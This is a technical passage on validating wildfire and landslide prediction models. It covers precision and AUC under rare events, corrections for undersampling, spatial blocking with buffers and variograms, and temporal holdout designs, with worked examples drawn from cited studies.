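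The scores at a threshold of 0.5 overstate the models' skill just as much. The forest model had a recall of 0.965, a precision of 0.756 and an F1 of 0.848, but flagging every point would have given an F1 of 0.851. The grassland model's F1 was 0.794, compared with 0.895 for flagging every point. The forest figures imply a false positive rate of nearly 0.9, so the model flagged almost all the non-fires as well as almost all the fires. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a flagged cell-day would be only about 9% more likely to burn than the average cell-day.

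The number of non-events can also make a model look worse than it is. Pádua and colleagues used ten non-fires per fire in cross-validation and a hundred per fire in the two state parks held out of training. They describe the park results as weaker. In the larger park, their random forest's PR-AUC was 0.100, down from 0.300 in cross-validation, but its ROC-AUC rose from 0.790 to 0.893. The extra non-fires had lowered the chance level for PR-AUC from 0.091 to 0.010, so the model went from about three times chance to about ten times. At least for this model, the lower PR-AUC probably reflects the extra non-fires more than any difficulty in transferring to the park.

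The boosted-tree model, XGBoost, had a recall of 0.947 and a precision of 0.018 in the same park. On a test set with one non-fire for every fire, its precision would have been about 0.65.

### Correcting for undersampling

If the researcher drew the non-events at random from the whole area and season, they can correct precision by weighting the false alarms. When the test set includes one in every 1,000 non-events, each false alarm represents 1,000, so the researcher multiplies the number of false alarms by 1,000 before calculating precision. This gives the same answer as the formula with the true prevalence. Weighting doesn't work if the sampling rules left out some kinds of non-event, because it can't account for cases missing from the test set. The corrected precision is also very uncertain when the sample has few false alarms, since each one counts as 1,000.

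Undersampling the training data, by contrast, is legitimate as long as the test data keep their true balance. Caron and colleagues tried keeping between 5% and 100% of the fire-free samples and chose the share that scored best on validation data. In most of their set-ups the best share was 30% to 50%, well above the share that would usually give equal numbers of fires and non-fires. *Proof of Concept* (2026), which predicts firefighting demand as well as fire risk, used the same range and also chose the share by validation score. If the validation data are also undersampled, though, this procedure yields a share suited to the wrong prevalence.

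A model trained on undersampled data gives probabilities that are too high. If the researcher kept a share k of the non-events at random, the correction is:

true odds = k × model's odds

where the odds are the probability of a fire divided by the probability of no fire. If the team kept one non-fire in a thousand, a predicted probability of 50% (odds of 1) corresponds to odds of 0.001, or a real probability of about 0.1%. The correction keeps the ranking of the cell-days, so it has no effect on ROC-AUC or PR-AUC, but it changes what a threshold of 0.5 means.

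Giving fires extra weight during training has a similar effect. In *WildfireSpreadBench* (2026), a study of fire-spread forecasts, a model with a high PR-AUC flagged, at a threshold of 0.5, four to five times the area that burned. The study attributes this to the extra weight on fires and recommends reporting the ratio of predicted to observed fire area alongside the ranking scores.

### Non-events that are easy to reject

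The scores depend on the kind of non-events as well as their number. Lakes, bare desert and wet months have almost no fires, and a model can learn this from very little data, so it easily classifies every such unit in the test set correctly.

A hypothetical map has a dry region and a wet region, each with a million cell-days. Fires occur on 1% of cell-days in the dry region and 0.01% in the wet region, so there are 10,000 dry fires and 100 wet ones. A model gives every dry cell-day a score of 1 and every wet cell-day a score of 0, so its scores depend only on the region.

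A dry fire outranks all the wet non-fires, which are 50.2% of the total, and ties with the dry non-fires, which are the other 49.8%. Ties count half, so it outranks 0.502 + 0.249 = 0.751 of the non-fires on average. A wet fire ties with the wet non-fires and ranks below the dry ones, which gives 0.251. About 99% of the fires are in the dry region, so

ROC-AUC = 0.99 × 0.751 + 0.01 × 0.251 = 0.75

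The model gives every cell-day within a region the same score, so it does not distinguish a windy August afternoon from a rainy one, and its ROC-AUC inside either region is 0.5. If the quiet region never burned and covered 90% of the area, a model that scored this way would reach a ROC-AUC of 0.95 over the whole map. A researcher could therefore raise ROC-AUC by drawing a larger study area around the same fires.

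Spatial blocking doesn't remove this effect, because a held-out patch usually contains both kinds of land, and a model trained on other patches has already learned that lakes don't burn. That knowledge may help a national agency decide which provinces need aircraft, but it doesn't help a district manager who wants to know which of the next ten days is dangerous.

Weather forecasters described the problem long before the current wildfire models. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather. The best available forecast is a random draw from the island's climatology, its long-run distribution of weather. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of temperatures on each island and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. When the islands had the same average temperature, three standard scores,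 including one based on ROC-AUC, showed no skill. As they made one island warmer and the other colder, all three scores rose, although the forecasts were still random draws.

They found the same thing in real data from 25 winters of rainfall forecasts over the United States. They calculated the equitable threat score, which measures hits as a share of all hits, misses and false alarms, adjusted for hits expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often rain there was heavy enough to count as an event, scored each group and averaged the results.

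Pooling can also hide places where a forecast fails. In another simulation by Hamill and Juras, the forecasts were useless on one island, with a threat score of about zero, and scored 0.53 on the other. The event was much more common on the second island, which supplied over 98% of the hits, so the pooled score was 0.50. A pooled fire score can likewise come almost entirely from the most fire-prone part of the map.

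### Scoring against the local climate

Hamill and Juras recommend calculating the score separately within groups that have similar event rates, then averaging if a single number is necessary. For fires, this means comparing each fire only with non-fires from the same region and season. In the two-region example, this gives the correct score of 0.5. However, each group has a smaller sample, so the score for a region with only a few fires is very noisy. If the average weights regions by their number of cell-days, that score can count as much as one from a region with thousands of fires.

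Another option is to score a simple baseline on the same test set. The baseline gives each cell-day the past fire frequency of its region and month, calculated from the training years only. If it reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.90 and the full model reaches 0.92, the daily weather and vegetation data have added very little. Hamill and Juras similarly advise checking, for any score, that a forecast based only on local climatology gets the no-skill value. For a continuous quantity such as rainfall, the researcher can also define the event relative to local conditions, for example as a day above the local 90th percentile, so that it is equally common everywhere.

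Xu and colleagues use a simpler version of the grouping for their California models. They report one set of scores for the whole map and another for areas with more past fires, because large inactive areas can hide differences between models.

The Canadian fire data show how much the choice of non-events can matter. Porta and colleagues trained their models on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on 2023, an extreme fire year, with two sets of non-fires. The ordinary set covers all levels of the Fire Weather Index, a standard Canadian measure of fire danger based on temperature, humidity, wind and rain. Many of these non-fires come from days when the index was near zero. For the hard set, they matched the non-fires to the fires so that both had a similar spread of index values within each province, month and type of land cover.

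| Score on the 2023 season | Ordinary non-fires | Matched non-fires |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, PR-AUC | 0.570 | 0.271 |
| Best model, F1 | 0.603 | 0.374 |
| Fire Weather Index alone, PR-AUC | 0.431 | 0.211 |

Both tests used the same trained model and the same fires, and both held out a whole year, so the drop comes from the non-fires. Some of the drop may come from a different number of non-fires per fire, which would change PR-AUC and F1 even if the non-fires in both sets were equally hard to classify.

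Porta and colleagues also found that when the fire danger index was above 20, their best models did about as well as labelling every sample a fire. The sampling made this task trivial, since 77% of the samples with an index from 20 to 30 had a fire. In a real Canadian summer, most land stays unburned even on dangerous days, so a manager would get many more false alarms at these levels than there were in the test.

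Matching, however, gives a model no credit for using the weather, even though weather is a real cause of fire and changes from day to day. Porta and colleagues treat the matched result as a lower bound for an extreme season. An agency that runs the model every day from April to October will face both easy and hard days. Neither test set reproduces that mix, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

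Bonakdari and colleagues matched non-fires to fires by location instead of weather. They studied escaped fires in Québec, which are fires that firefighters failed to contain at the first attempt. They built a large pool of plausible non-fire points, leaving out lakes, land outside the province and a strict zone around each fire. Beyond that zone, the chance of accepting a point changed smoothly with its distance from the fires. They then chose one non-fire per fire so that the non-fires clustered as the fires did.

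To check the result, they used Ripley's K-function, which counts how many other points lie within a given distance of a typical point. By this measure, the final non-fires were statistically indistinguishable from the fires, so a model has less to gain from location within the province alone. The check doesn't measure how much a classifier's scores change, however. Because the dataset has equal numbers of fires and non-fires, precision also still needs correcting for the true prevalence of fires.

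### The dispute over PR-AUC and ROC-AUC

Many researchers replace ROC-AUC with PR-AUC when events are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) makes the best-known case for precision-recall curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated classifiers on 1,000 events with either 1,000 or 10,000 non-events. Each classifier's ROC curve was the same on both datasets, but its precision-recall curve changed. At a recall of 0.5, one classifier raised 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the unbalanced data, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

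They also simulated two classifiers with the same ROC-AUC, 0.8, one of which ranked many more events at the very top. The two precision-recall curves were clearly different. In real data on genes for small RNA molecules, with 111 events among 13,555 cases, five programs had ROC-AUCs from 0.71 to 0.89 and PR-AUCs from 0.015 to 0.106. The program with the best ROC-AUC did not have the best PR-AUC.

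McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that PR-AUC is the better way to compare models when events are rare. They show that both areas average the model's false positive rate over the scores it gives to the events. For each event, set the threshold at that event's score and call the resulting false positive rate FPR. Then

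ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR / share of all units flagged)

Precision divides by the share of units flagged, which is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count for more. If fires rank second and ninth among ten cell-days, ROC-AUC is 0.50 and PR-AUC is 0.36. Moving the first fire from second to first raises ROC-AUC to 0.56 and PR-AUC to 0.61. Moving the other fire from ninth to eighth also raises ROC-AUC to 0.56, but raises PR-AUC only to 0.375. The choice between ROC-AUC and PR-AUC therefore depends on which mistakes matter, whether or not events are rare.

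McDermott and colleagues recommend PR-AUC when false alarms are a serious problem and users act only on the highest scores, as with a drone team that can survey 20 cells a day. They recommend ROC-AUC when missed events are much worse than false alarms, or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed PR-AUC was better for rare events. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that had not made the claim.

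The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly discuss what a reader can learn from a plot, and a precision-recall curve at the true prevalence shows a fire manager what share of warnings will be wrong. McDermott and colleagues discuss using the area under a curve to choose between models, and they accept that a high ROC-AUC can mislead readers about how well a model will work. But the California results show that a precision-recall curve misleads just as easily if the test set has far too many fires.

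PR-AUC can also favour regions that burn often over regions that rarely burn. McDermott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that raises PR-AUC most is in the group where events are common. They simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall score. Choosing by ROC-AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing by PR-AUC favoured the 5% group, and in one version of the experiment the ranking in the 1% group got worse. In four real datasets the effect was mild and appeared mainly where the groups' event rates differed most. Fire rates can differ far more than fivefold across one country, so a team that tunes its model by PR-AUC should also check the ranking within regions where fires are rarer.

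## Spatial blocking: holding out patches of ground

Even with well-chosen non-events, a random split puts pixels from the same fire in both the training and test sets. Spatial blocking prevents most of this by holding out whole patches of ground inside the study area. The score depends heavily on how wide the patches are and whether a gap separates them from the training data.

### The procedure step by step

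Suppose a team has daily fire records for a region 100 km on a side, divided into 1 km cells. A spatially blocked cross-validation could run like this:

1. Lay a grid of larger squares, say 10 km wide, over the region. Each square is a block, and every cell-day belongs to the block that contains its cell, whatever the date.
2. Assign each of the 100 blocks to one of ten folds, so that every fold consists of ten whole blocks.
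3. Set one fold aside as the test set.
4. Remove from the training data every cell-day in a buffer around the test blocks, say 5 km wide. These cell-days serve neither for training nor for testing in this round.
5. Fit the model on the remaining data. Any preparation that learns from data, such as filling gaps with a median, must use these data only.
6. Score the model on the test fold.
7. Put the removed data back and repeat from step 3 with the next fold, until every fold has been the test set once. Report the average score and its spread.

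Step 1 ignores the date, so the training set still contains the same dry week in other parts of the region.

Buffers can remove a lot of training data. A strip of width b around a square block of width L has an area of 4Lb + πb². For a 10 km block and a 5 km buffer, this is about 279 km², nearly three times the area of the block itself. If ten test blocks are scattered across the region, their buffers can remove up to 28% of it, on top of the 10% held out. If the same ten blocks form a single patch of 20 by 50 km, the buffer removes only about 8%. But that patch may contain all of the region's high ground, and the model would then have to predict for terrain missing from its training data.

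Roberts and colleagues limit this problem by spreading each fold over the map in a repeating pattern, or by drawing many random assignments of blocks to folds and keeping the one in which predictor values are most similar across folds. Where computing time allows, they prefer to make every block its own fold, because each model then trains on as much data as possible.

Cross-validation produces several models, but the team needs one to use. It can train a new model on all the data and report the blocked score for it. That score is probably a little too low, because the new model is trained on more data. Alternatively, the team can keep all the cross-validation models and average their predictions, so that the score applies to exactly the models in use.

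### Squares, clusters, catchments and single points

Because a square grid doesn't follow the landscape, a block can span a large change in altitude or join two separate populations on opposite banks of a river, as Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*. One alternative is to group the data points by their coordinates with a clustering algorithm, as Ploton and colleagues did with their forest pixels. Clusters tend to be rounder than squares, so fewer points lie near an edge, but some algorithms produce different boundaries each time they run.

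Researchers can also use natural units such as river catchments or mountain ranges as blocks. A catchment is a sensible block for landslides because its slopes often share rock, soil and storms.

Buffered leave-one-out testing holds out one unit at a time, with a buffer around it, instead of using blocks. Ploton and colleagues used it to see how skill declined with distance. It requires a new model for every test unit, which is impractical for a million cell-days. Each test set also contains either one event or one non-event, so the researcher has to pool the predictions before calculating a ROC-AUC. Leave-one-disc-out testing holds out every unit within some distance of a chosen point and puts a buffer around the whole group.

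Two free R packages build most of these designs. The blockCV package draws square or hexagonal blocks, assigns them to folds and can estimate a suitable block width. The spatialsample package, by Mahoney and colleagues, makes squares, clusters and discs and can add a buffer to any of them. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026), which predicts norovirus levels at 152 sewage treatment sites, gives a typical use of blockCV. The study groups the sites with a regular grid, assigns the grid cells to ten folds, and sets the cell width to roughly the distance within which sites have similar norovirus levels.

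### Choosing the block width with a variogram

Researchers usually estimate that distance with a variogram, a curve that shows how dissimilarity grows with distance. To draw one, take all pairs of points that lie about a distance h apart and calculate

γ(h) = average of (difference between the two values)² / 2

If two pairs of cells 1 km apart differ in dryness by 1 and 3 units, γ is (1 + 9) / 4 = 2.5. If two pairs 10 km apart differ by 4 and 6 units, γ is (16 + 36) / 4 = 13. Typically, γ rises with distance and then levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, the value at one point is of little use for predicting the value at another.

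Researchers disagree about which variable's range should set the block size. Some argue for the range of the model's residuals. Two neighbouring cells may burn alike because both are dry, but if the model already accounts for dryness, only the residuals can make one cell informative about the other. If the model has overfitted, however, as in the forest-biomass study, the residual range is misleadingly short and the recommended blocks are too small.

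Roberts and colleagues treat the range of residual autocorrelation as a minimum block size, and they suggest starting from the variogram of the raw data. In their example, a random forest predicted where Douglas fir grows in western North America. Its residuals were uncorrelated beyond about 220 km, yet its ROC-AUC kept falling as they moved the test data much further away. They think the model had fitted regional patterns that don't hold over long distances, and that fitting these patterns had also removed them from the residuals.

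The range of the predictors is easy to measure before fitting any model, but it can be too long to use as a block size. Weather may stay similar over hundreds of kilometres, which would leave a small country with two or three blocks. Roberts and colleagues note that if values stay related over more than half the width of the study area, no arrangement of blocks can make the folds independent.

For fire occurrence, the range of the response is probably the best starting point, with the residual range as a minimum. The response range is less reliable when events are rare, because the variogram then depends on few pairs. For labels of 0 and 1, the variogram is half the share of pairs with different labels. If 0.1% of cells burned, only about 0.2% of distant pairs differ, and a few large fires determine the shape of the curve. The width of the largest burned patches is a useful check on the estimated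 range.

A gap equal to the range may be too short, even when the range is estimated correctly. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) derives a separation equal to the range multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the image's width in pixels. The theory doesn't determine the constant in that factor, so it doesn't give a distance in metres. The paper also estimates that an image n pixels on a side with a range of r pixels contains on the order of n²/r² independent samples. An image of a million pixels with a range of 50 pixels therefore contains about 400. If a model classifies 90% of those pixels correctly, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.03 if all the pixels were independent.

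Both this paper and Roberts and colleagues recommend elongated blocks where values stay similar further in one direction than another. For example, a model that lacks a temperature variable may have errors that stay related much further from north to south than from east to west.

The New Mexico burn-severity study shows why the range has to set the gap between training and test data. Pascolini-Campbell and colleagues drew a variogram for the Doagy Fire, one of the smaller of their eight fires. Severity values quickly became less alike over the first few hundred metres, and the curve levelled off between 1 and 2 km. Their widest sample spacing was 1,120 m, near the bottom of that interval, so even the thinned pixels were probably related to their neighbours.

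A second check on the same fire suggests that location mattered. When three variables describing the pixels' spatial arrangement were added, one of them ranked second in importance. A blocked test would have needed blocks wider than 2 km, and preferably wider than the 4 km squares of the weather data. The Doagy Fire covered about 52 km², which is room for only about three 4 km squares, so the natural block is the whole fire.

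### Blocks that touch: the Palisades Fire

Without a buffer, test units near the edge of a block have training units just across the boundary. In a square block of width L, the average distance from a point to the nearest edge is only L/6, or about 167 m for a 1 km block.

*Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* used blocks of this size without a buffer. The study predicts which of 9,883 inspected homes the 2025 Palisades Fire in Los Angeles destroyed, from terrain, vegetation and the layout of buildings and roads. The fire destroyed 5,566 of them, or 56%, so this is not a rare event and the chance level for PR-AUC is 0.56. The study ran five-fold cross-validation twice, once with random folds and once with 1 km squares, and compared gradient-boosted trees with logistic regression:

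| Model and predictors | ROC-AUC, random folds | ROC-AUC, 1 km blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, all predictors | 0.921 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression, all predictors | 0.798 | 0.756 |
| Boosted trees, terrain and distance to wildland only | 0.801 | 0.697 |
| Logistic regression, terrain and distance to wildland only | 0.709 | 0.692 |

When both models had all the predictors, the boosted trees led by 0.12 under random folds, but the lead disappeared under blocking. PR-AUC for the boosted trees fell from 0.938 to 0.769. The blocked scores vary by 0.06 to 0.09 between folds, so neither model is demonstrably better at ranking homes.

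Logistic regression also gave more reliable probabilities. Its recalibration slope was 1.02, where 1 means that predicted probabilities are neither too extreme nor too moderate. The boosted trees had a slope of 0.69, so their probabilities were too extreme. A city planner who saw only the random-fold results would have chosen the wrong model.

The study repeated the blocked test of the boosted trees with other block sizes:

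| Block width | Average distance to the nearest edge | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 83 m | 0.809 |
| 1 km | 167 m | 0.756 |
| 2 km | 333 m | 0.765 |

The 500 m blocks recovered about a third of the gap between the 1 km score and the random score. Homes in the study area typically stand 2.6 m from the next building, so a grid line can run between two near-identical houses. Several predictors also describe the surroundings out to 300 m, so nearby homes on opposite sides of a line have similar values for those predictors. The small difference between the 1 km and 2 km scores is well within the variation between folds.

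The score may still be too high or too low for reasons that block width cannot reveal. The model's errors on the held-out homes remained strongly clustered. Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbours are unrelated and near 1 when they are alike, was between 0.48 and 0.55 for the errors and 0.59 for the destruction itself. The study attributes this clustering to the path of the fire, flying embers and firefighting, none of which the predictors describe. All the homes were also in the same fire, under the same wind, so blocks within it measure how well a model transfers between neighbourhoods, not how well it would predict another fire.

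### Tests against a known answer

A drop in the score doesn't prove that the lower score is right. To check, researchers use simulated data, because they need to know the true error.

Roberts and colleagues generated 100 artificial landscapes of 50 by 50 cells, using the same rules each time to determine a species' abundance from environmental variables. They trained a random forest on each landscape and used its error on the other 99 as the true error. Random folds greatly underestimated this error, and blocked folds came closer. The residuals were correlated over about 10 cells, but blocks had to be substantially wider than that to give a good estimate. This agrees with the L/6 rule, since the average cell in a 10-cell block is less than two cells from the edge.

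Mahoney and colleagues extended this simulation to compare more designs and many settings for each. They counted how often a design's estimate fell within a target range that contains 90% of the true errors. The average true error was 0.715, measured as root mean squared error (RMSE), and these are the results for the best settings of each design:

| Design | Estimated error | Runs within the target range |
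|---|---|---|
| Square blocks with a buffer | 0.738 | 61% |
| Clusters with a buffer | 0.694 | 60% |
| Discs with a buffer | 0.718 | 60% |
| Single points with a buffer | 0.524 | 7% |
| Random folds | 0.43 to 0.48 | 2% |

The best settings put the centre of the test set 24% to 41% of the landscape's width away from the training data. The response was spatially correlated over about 25% of the width on average, which supports using that range as a guide. Nobody knows the best settings in advance, and across all the settings tried, clusters hit the target in 37% of runs, discs in 32% and squares in 28%. Even at the best settings, about four runs in ten missed, so one blocked score from one landscape is a rough estimate.

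The result for single points contradicts Roberts and colleagues, who found that a buffer as wide as the residual range was enough. Part of the gap may come from how the RMSE was averaged. With only one test point, the RMSE is the absolute error at that point, so if Mahoney and colleagues averaged it over folds, they obtained a mean absolute error. That is about 0.8 times the RMSE when errors follow a bell curve. Dividing 0.524 by 0.8 gives about 0.66, which is much closer to the true value.

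A test with a more realistic layout of data comes from Stock (2025), in *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation*. Stock wanted to know how well satellite measurements of colour predict chlorophyll in the Baltic Sea. Ships sample the sea unevenly, so he kept the places and dates of 2,728 real measurements but replaced the chlorophyll values with synthetic ones that he knew for the whole sea. From these he drew 1,426 data sets, always taking whole research cruises. He trained three models on each, calculated their true error from more than 380,000 points across the sea, and compared it with the estimates from different test designs. The table gives the average percentage error:

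| Model | True error | Random folds | Best automatic blocks | Whole subbasins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 40% | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Random forest | 49% | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| Random forest with coordinates | 54% | 24% | 31% | 37% |

Random folds ranked the models in nearly the reverse of their true order. The random forest with coordinates was the worst of the three, but it came out best under random folds in over 99% of the data sets. Holding out whole subbasins of the sea gave the most accurate estimate for this model, but the model still came out best in more than half of the data sets. Blocking therefore reduced the bias towards complex models without removing it. On another measure, RMSE, holding out subbasins slightly overstated the random forest's error (0.23 against a true 0.21).

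Stock varied block width from 2 to 300 km and found that it mattered far more than any other setting. For the percentage error, widths above 200 km were among the best choices in 75% to 85% of the data sets, depending on the model. Hexagonal and square blocks gave almost the same results, as did five and ten folds. He suggests square blocks, ten folds and systematic assignment of blocks to folds as defaults.

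The variograms helped less than textbooks suggest. None of the curves for the satellite predictors levelled off within 500 km, so they showed only that the blocks should be large. The correlograms, which plot similarity against distance, levelled off near 200 km for three predictors and near 300 km for two, which gave a usable block width. Stock recommends trying a range of widths when neither tool gives a clear answer. He predicted a continuous quantity, so his results cannot show how recall or precision would behave for rare events.

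### Wider blocks and fewer landslides in Peru

In a small study area, blocks wide enough to be safe are too few for the test. *Multi-scale spatial validation and probability calibration of pixel-based landslide susceptibility modeling* (Quiroz, 2026) maps landslide risk across 32 km² of the northern Peruvian Andes. Quiroz took thousands of 10 m pixels from the 25 landslides in the data, and an equal number of non-landslide pixels at least 300 m from any mapped slide, then ran five-fold blocked tests of a random forest with blocks of different widths.

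Quiroz chose blocks wider than the average landslide, which is about 393 m across, to reduce the chance of splitting one slide between training and test. This helps less than it seems, because a grid line can cut a slide much smaller than the block. If a slide of width d falls at random on a grid of width L, the chance that at least one line cuts it is 1 − (1 − d/L)². For the average slide this gives:

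| Block width | Blocks in 32 km² | Chance that a line cuts an average slide | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | about 89 | 88% | 0.91 |
| 750 m | about 57 | 77% | 0.90 |
| 900 m | about 40 | 68% | 0.85 |
| 1,200 m | about 22 | 55% | some folds lack one class |
| 1,500 m | about 14 | 46% | some folds lack one class |

The largest slide covers 83 hectares, about 1 km across if it were round, so it cannot fit in a 900 m block. Some of the fall in ROC-AUC probably comes from splitting fewer slides, and the score at 900 m may still be too high. Assigning each whole landslide to a single block would prevent splitting without wider blocks.

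Quiroz settled on 900 m blocks as a compromise because, from 1,200 m, some folds had only landslide pixels or only non-landslide pixels, which leaves their ROC-AUC undefined. The study tested only blocked designs, so it shows how the score changes with block width but not how much a random split would have inflated it.

It also measured whether the scores worked as probabilities. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 at every width. Always predicting 50% on balanced data would give 0.25. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, stayed below 0.18. Quiroz calls this acceptable, but a gap approaching 18 percentage points is large for anyone setting a warning threshold. The probabilities also apply only to a sample in which half the pixels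 are landslides, while the 25 slides cover about 13% of the study area.

### A high score after blocking: Portugal

Blocking doesn't always lower the score. Laghmich, Ariche and Ahayk (2026), in *Assessing Wildfire Susceptibility in Mediterranean Forest Ecosystems*, mapped the parts of Portugal most likely to burn. They took more than 200,000 satellite fire detections from 2015 to 2024, thinned them to 1,000 points to avoid near-duplicates, and added 1,000 random points with no detection in that decade. Their gradient-boosted model used vegetation greenness, land cover, slope, surface temperature, wind speed and distance to settlements as predictors. Under blocked cross-validation with 78 folds, its ROC-AUC was 0.951.

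Laghmich and colleagues argue that blocking rules out geographic memorisation, and they attribute the high score to the sharp contrast between Portugal's forested north and its drier southern plains, which have less to burn. They may well be right, but a score that depends on this contrast is much less useful than it looks. As in the example of the dry and wet regions, a model can rank northern points above southern ones without distinguishing the more dangerous northern hillsides from the safer ones.

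The width of the blocks determines how easily it can do so, and the number of folds doesn't fix that width. If the 78 folds were equal squares that covered the whole country, each would be about 34 km wide. A held-out square in the north would then have northern squares on most sides, so the model would have plenty of training data from similar terrain. To judge how well the blocks separate training and test data, a reader needs a map of the blocks, the size of any buffer, and the variogram of the fire points. The score from a random split of the same 2,000 points would also help. Thinning had already removed most near-duplicates, so the random and blocked scores might be close, and a small gap would reflect the thinning as much as the model's ability to generalise.

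Wider blocks cannot fix a separate problem with the predictors. Greenness is averaged over 2015 to 2024, the same years as the fires, and the land-cover map dates from 2024. A forest that burned in 2017 may have been less green for years afterwards, and the 2024 map may show it as shrubland. The model could therefore be detecting the scars of fires it is supposed to predict, and blocking would not reveal this because scars look much the same in every block. To rule this out, the researchers would have to use values of both predictors from before each fire, and from matching dates for the non-fires.

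The non-fires may also have been easy to reject. Laghmich and colleagues removed fire detections in built-up areas, but drew the non-fires at random from land without a detection. If some of these points fell in towns, the model could classify them correctly from land cover alone. To judge this, a reader would need to know how many non-fires lay on land that could burn, and how far they were from the nearest fire. The precision of 86% also does not apply to the real map, because the study used equal numbers of fires and non-fires.

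The published averages suggest that the share of fires varied widely between blocks. On 1,000 fires and 1,000 non-fires, an accuracy of 90.0% and a recall of 87.1% would imply a precision of 92.5%, well above the reported 86.2%. One would expect this gap when averaging over blocks that range from mostly burned to hardly burned, which would fit a strong regional contrast.

Two further tests on the existing data would show how much of the 0.951 comes from that contrast. The first is the coordinates-only check from the forest-biomass study, scored with the same 78 folds. The second is a separate ROC-AUC calculation for the north and the south.

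## Temporal holdout: training on the past and testing on later events

Spatial blocking can leave records from the same dry week in both the training and test data, but forecasters don't have records from the week they are trying to predict. In a temporal holdout, researchers train the model on earlier periods and test it on later ones.

### What leaks from one day to the next

Under a labelling rule like IberFire's, a fire that burns from 1 to 10 August gives each of its cells up to ten positive cell-days. A random split may then train the model on a hillside's positive labels for 4 and 6 August and test it on the same hillside for 5 August.

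Drought lasts much longer than a single fire. Deep soil and heavy logs dry out over months, so two July days in one drought have almost the same dryness values even if three weeks apart. A flexible model can learn that a certain dryness value belongs to the summer of 2022, when many fires burned, and rate all the other days of that summer as dangerous.

Predictors that average past weather tie the days together more tightly still. Pádua and colleagues give their models a running average of heat, humidity, rain and vegetation greenness, which they update each day:

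today's average = α × today's value + (1 − α) × yesterday's average, with α = 1 − 2^(−1/h)

Here h is the half-life, the number of days it takes a day's weight to halve. With a half-life of seven days, α is 0.094, so yesterday's average gets 91% of the weight in today's average. Brazil's official fire-danger index uses a longer record, 120 days of rainfall.

These averages use only past weather, so an agency could calculate them in real time. They cause a problem when a random split puts one of two consecutive days in the training set and the other in the test set. An average centred on the date would be worse because it also includes the days after a fire. The ten-year greenness average in the Portuguese study has the same fault.

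### Overlapping windows in solar flare prediction

Many forecasting datasets consist of windows cut from one continuous record, and neighbouring windows can be nearly identical. Solar flare forecasting data are a clear example. Flares are bursts of radiation from magnetically active regions of the Sun, and forecasters predict them from the recent history of each region's magnetic field.

In *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model*, Ahmadzadeh, Aydin and colleagues (2021) used a benchmark that cuts these histories into 12-hour windows, each starting an hour after the last, so neighbouring windows share 11 hours of data. Under an 80/20 random split, the chance that at least one of a window's two nearest neighbours is in training is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. They showed that ignoring the dependence between neighbouring windows can inflate a model's scores.

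Major flares are also rare in this benchmark, with about 60 quiet windows for every window that precedes one. The few positive windows come in runs from the same regions, so a model can score much higher by recognising the region. The benchmark therefore has five partitions that cover separate periods, so researchers can train on one and test on another.

### Designs that split by date

A single forward split works like this:

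1. Choose a cut-off date, preferably outside the fire season.
2. Put everything before the cut-off in training and everything after it in the test set, and delete a gap between them if necessary.
3. Hold back the last year of the training period to choose the model's settings and its warning threshold.
4. As with spatial blocking, take medians, scaling factors and past fire rates from the training period only.
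5. Retrain the model with the chosen settings on the whole training period and score it once on the later data.

The weakness of this design is that it usually tests one or two seasons, which may be unusually quiet or unusually severe. Rolling splits repeat the procedure with a later cut-off each time. For a dataset that covers 2015 to 2021, the options look like this:

| Design | Training years | Test year |
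|---|---|---|
| Single forward split | 2015–2019 | 2020 and 2021 together |
| Rolling yearly splits | 2015–2018 | 2019 |
| | 2015–2019 | 2020 |
| | 2015–2020 | 2021 |
| Leave-one-year-out | All years except 2015 | 2015 |
| | All years except 2016, and so on | 2016, and so on |

The rolling splits test three separate seasons, but the earliest model has the least training data, so its score may underestimate the performance of a model trained on the full record. Some teams drop the oldest year whenever they add a new one, which keeps the amount of training data constant and removes data from conditions that may no longer apply.

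Leave-one-year-out validation tests all seven seasons, and each model trains on six years of data. But every model except the one tested on the final season also trains on later years. If 2020 was a record season, the model tested on 2018 has learned from extreme weather that no forecaster had seen by 2018. Any predictor that counts past fires in a cell also needs recalculating for each held-out year, or it will include the fires the model has to predict. Leave-one-year-out validation is still reasonable when a dataset has only a handful of fires a year and conditions have not changed much, as long as nobody reads the result as the score a forecaster would have had at the time.

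### How long the gap should be

A temporal gap between the training and test periods serves the same purpose as a spatial buffer. If each prediction uses the previous L days of weather and its label covers the next H days, the last training label extends H days past the cut-off, and the inputs for the first test day extend L days back. The gap must be at least L + H days to keep them from overlapping. It must also be longer than the longest fire, so that no fire that starts before the cut-off is still burning in the test period. With 30-day averages and next-day labels, the gap is 31 days. A running average with a seven-day half-life never drops old data entirely, but after 30 days only 5% of its value comes from before the gap.

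When data are split by year, winter often separates the training and test periods, so no extra gap is needed. In south-eastern Australia, though, the fire season runs across New Year, so a split on 1 January would cut one season in two.

The gap between the training and test periods should match the delay between an agency's last training data and the day it forecasts. An agency that retrains its model every night and forecasts the next day has data up to the day before, so a test with a month-long gap would understate how well its system works.

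### What a forward split leaves untested

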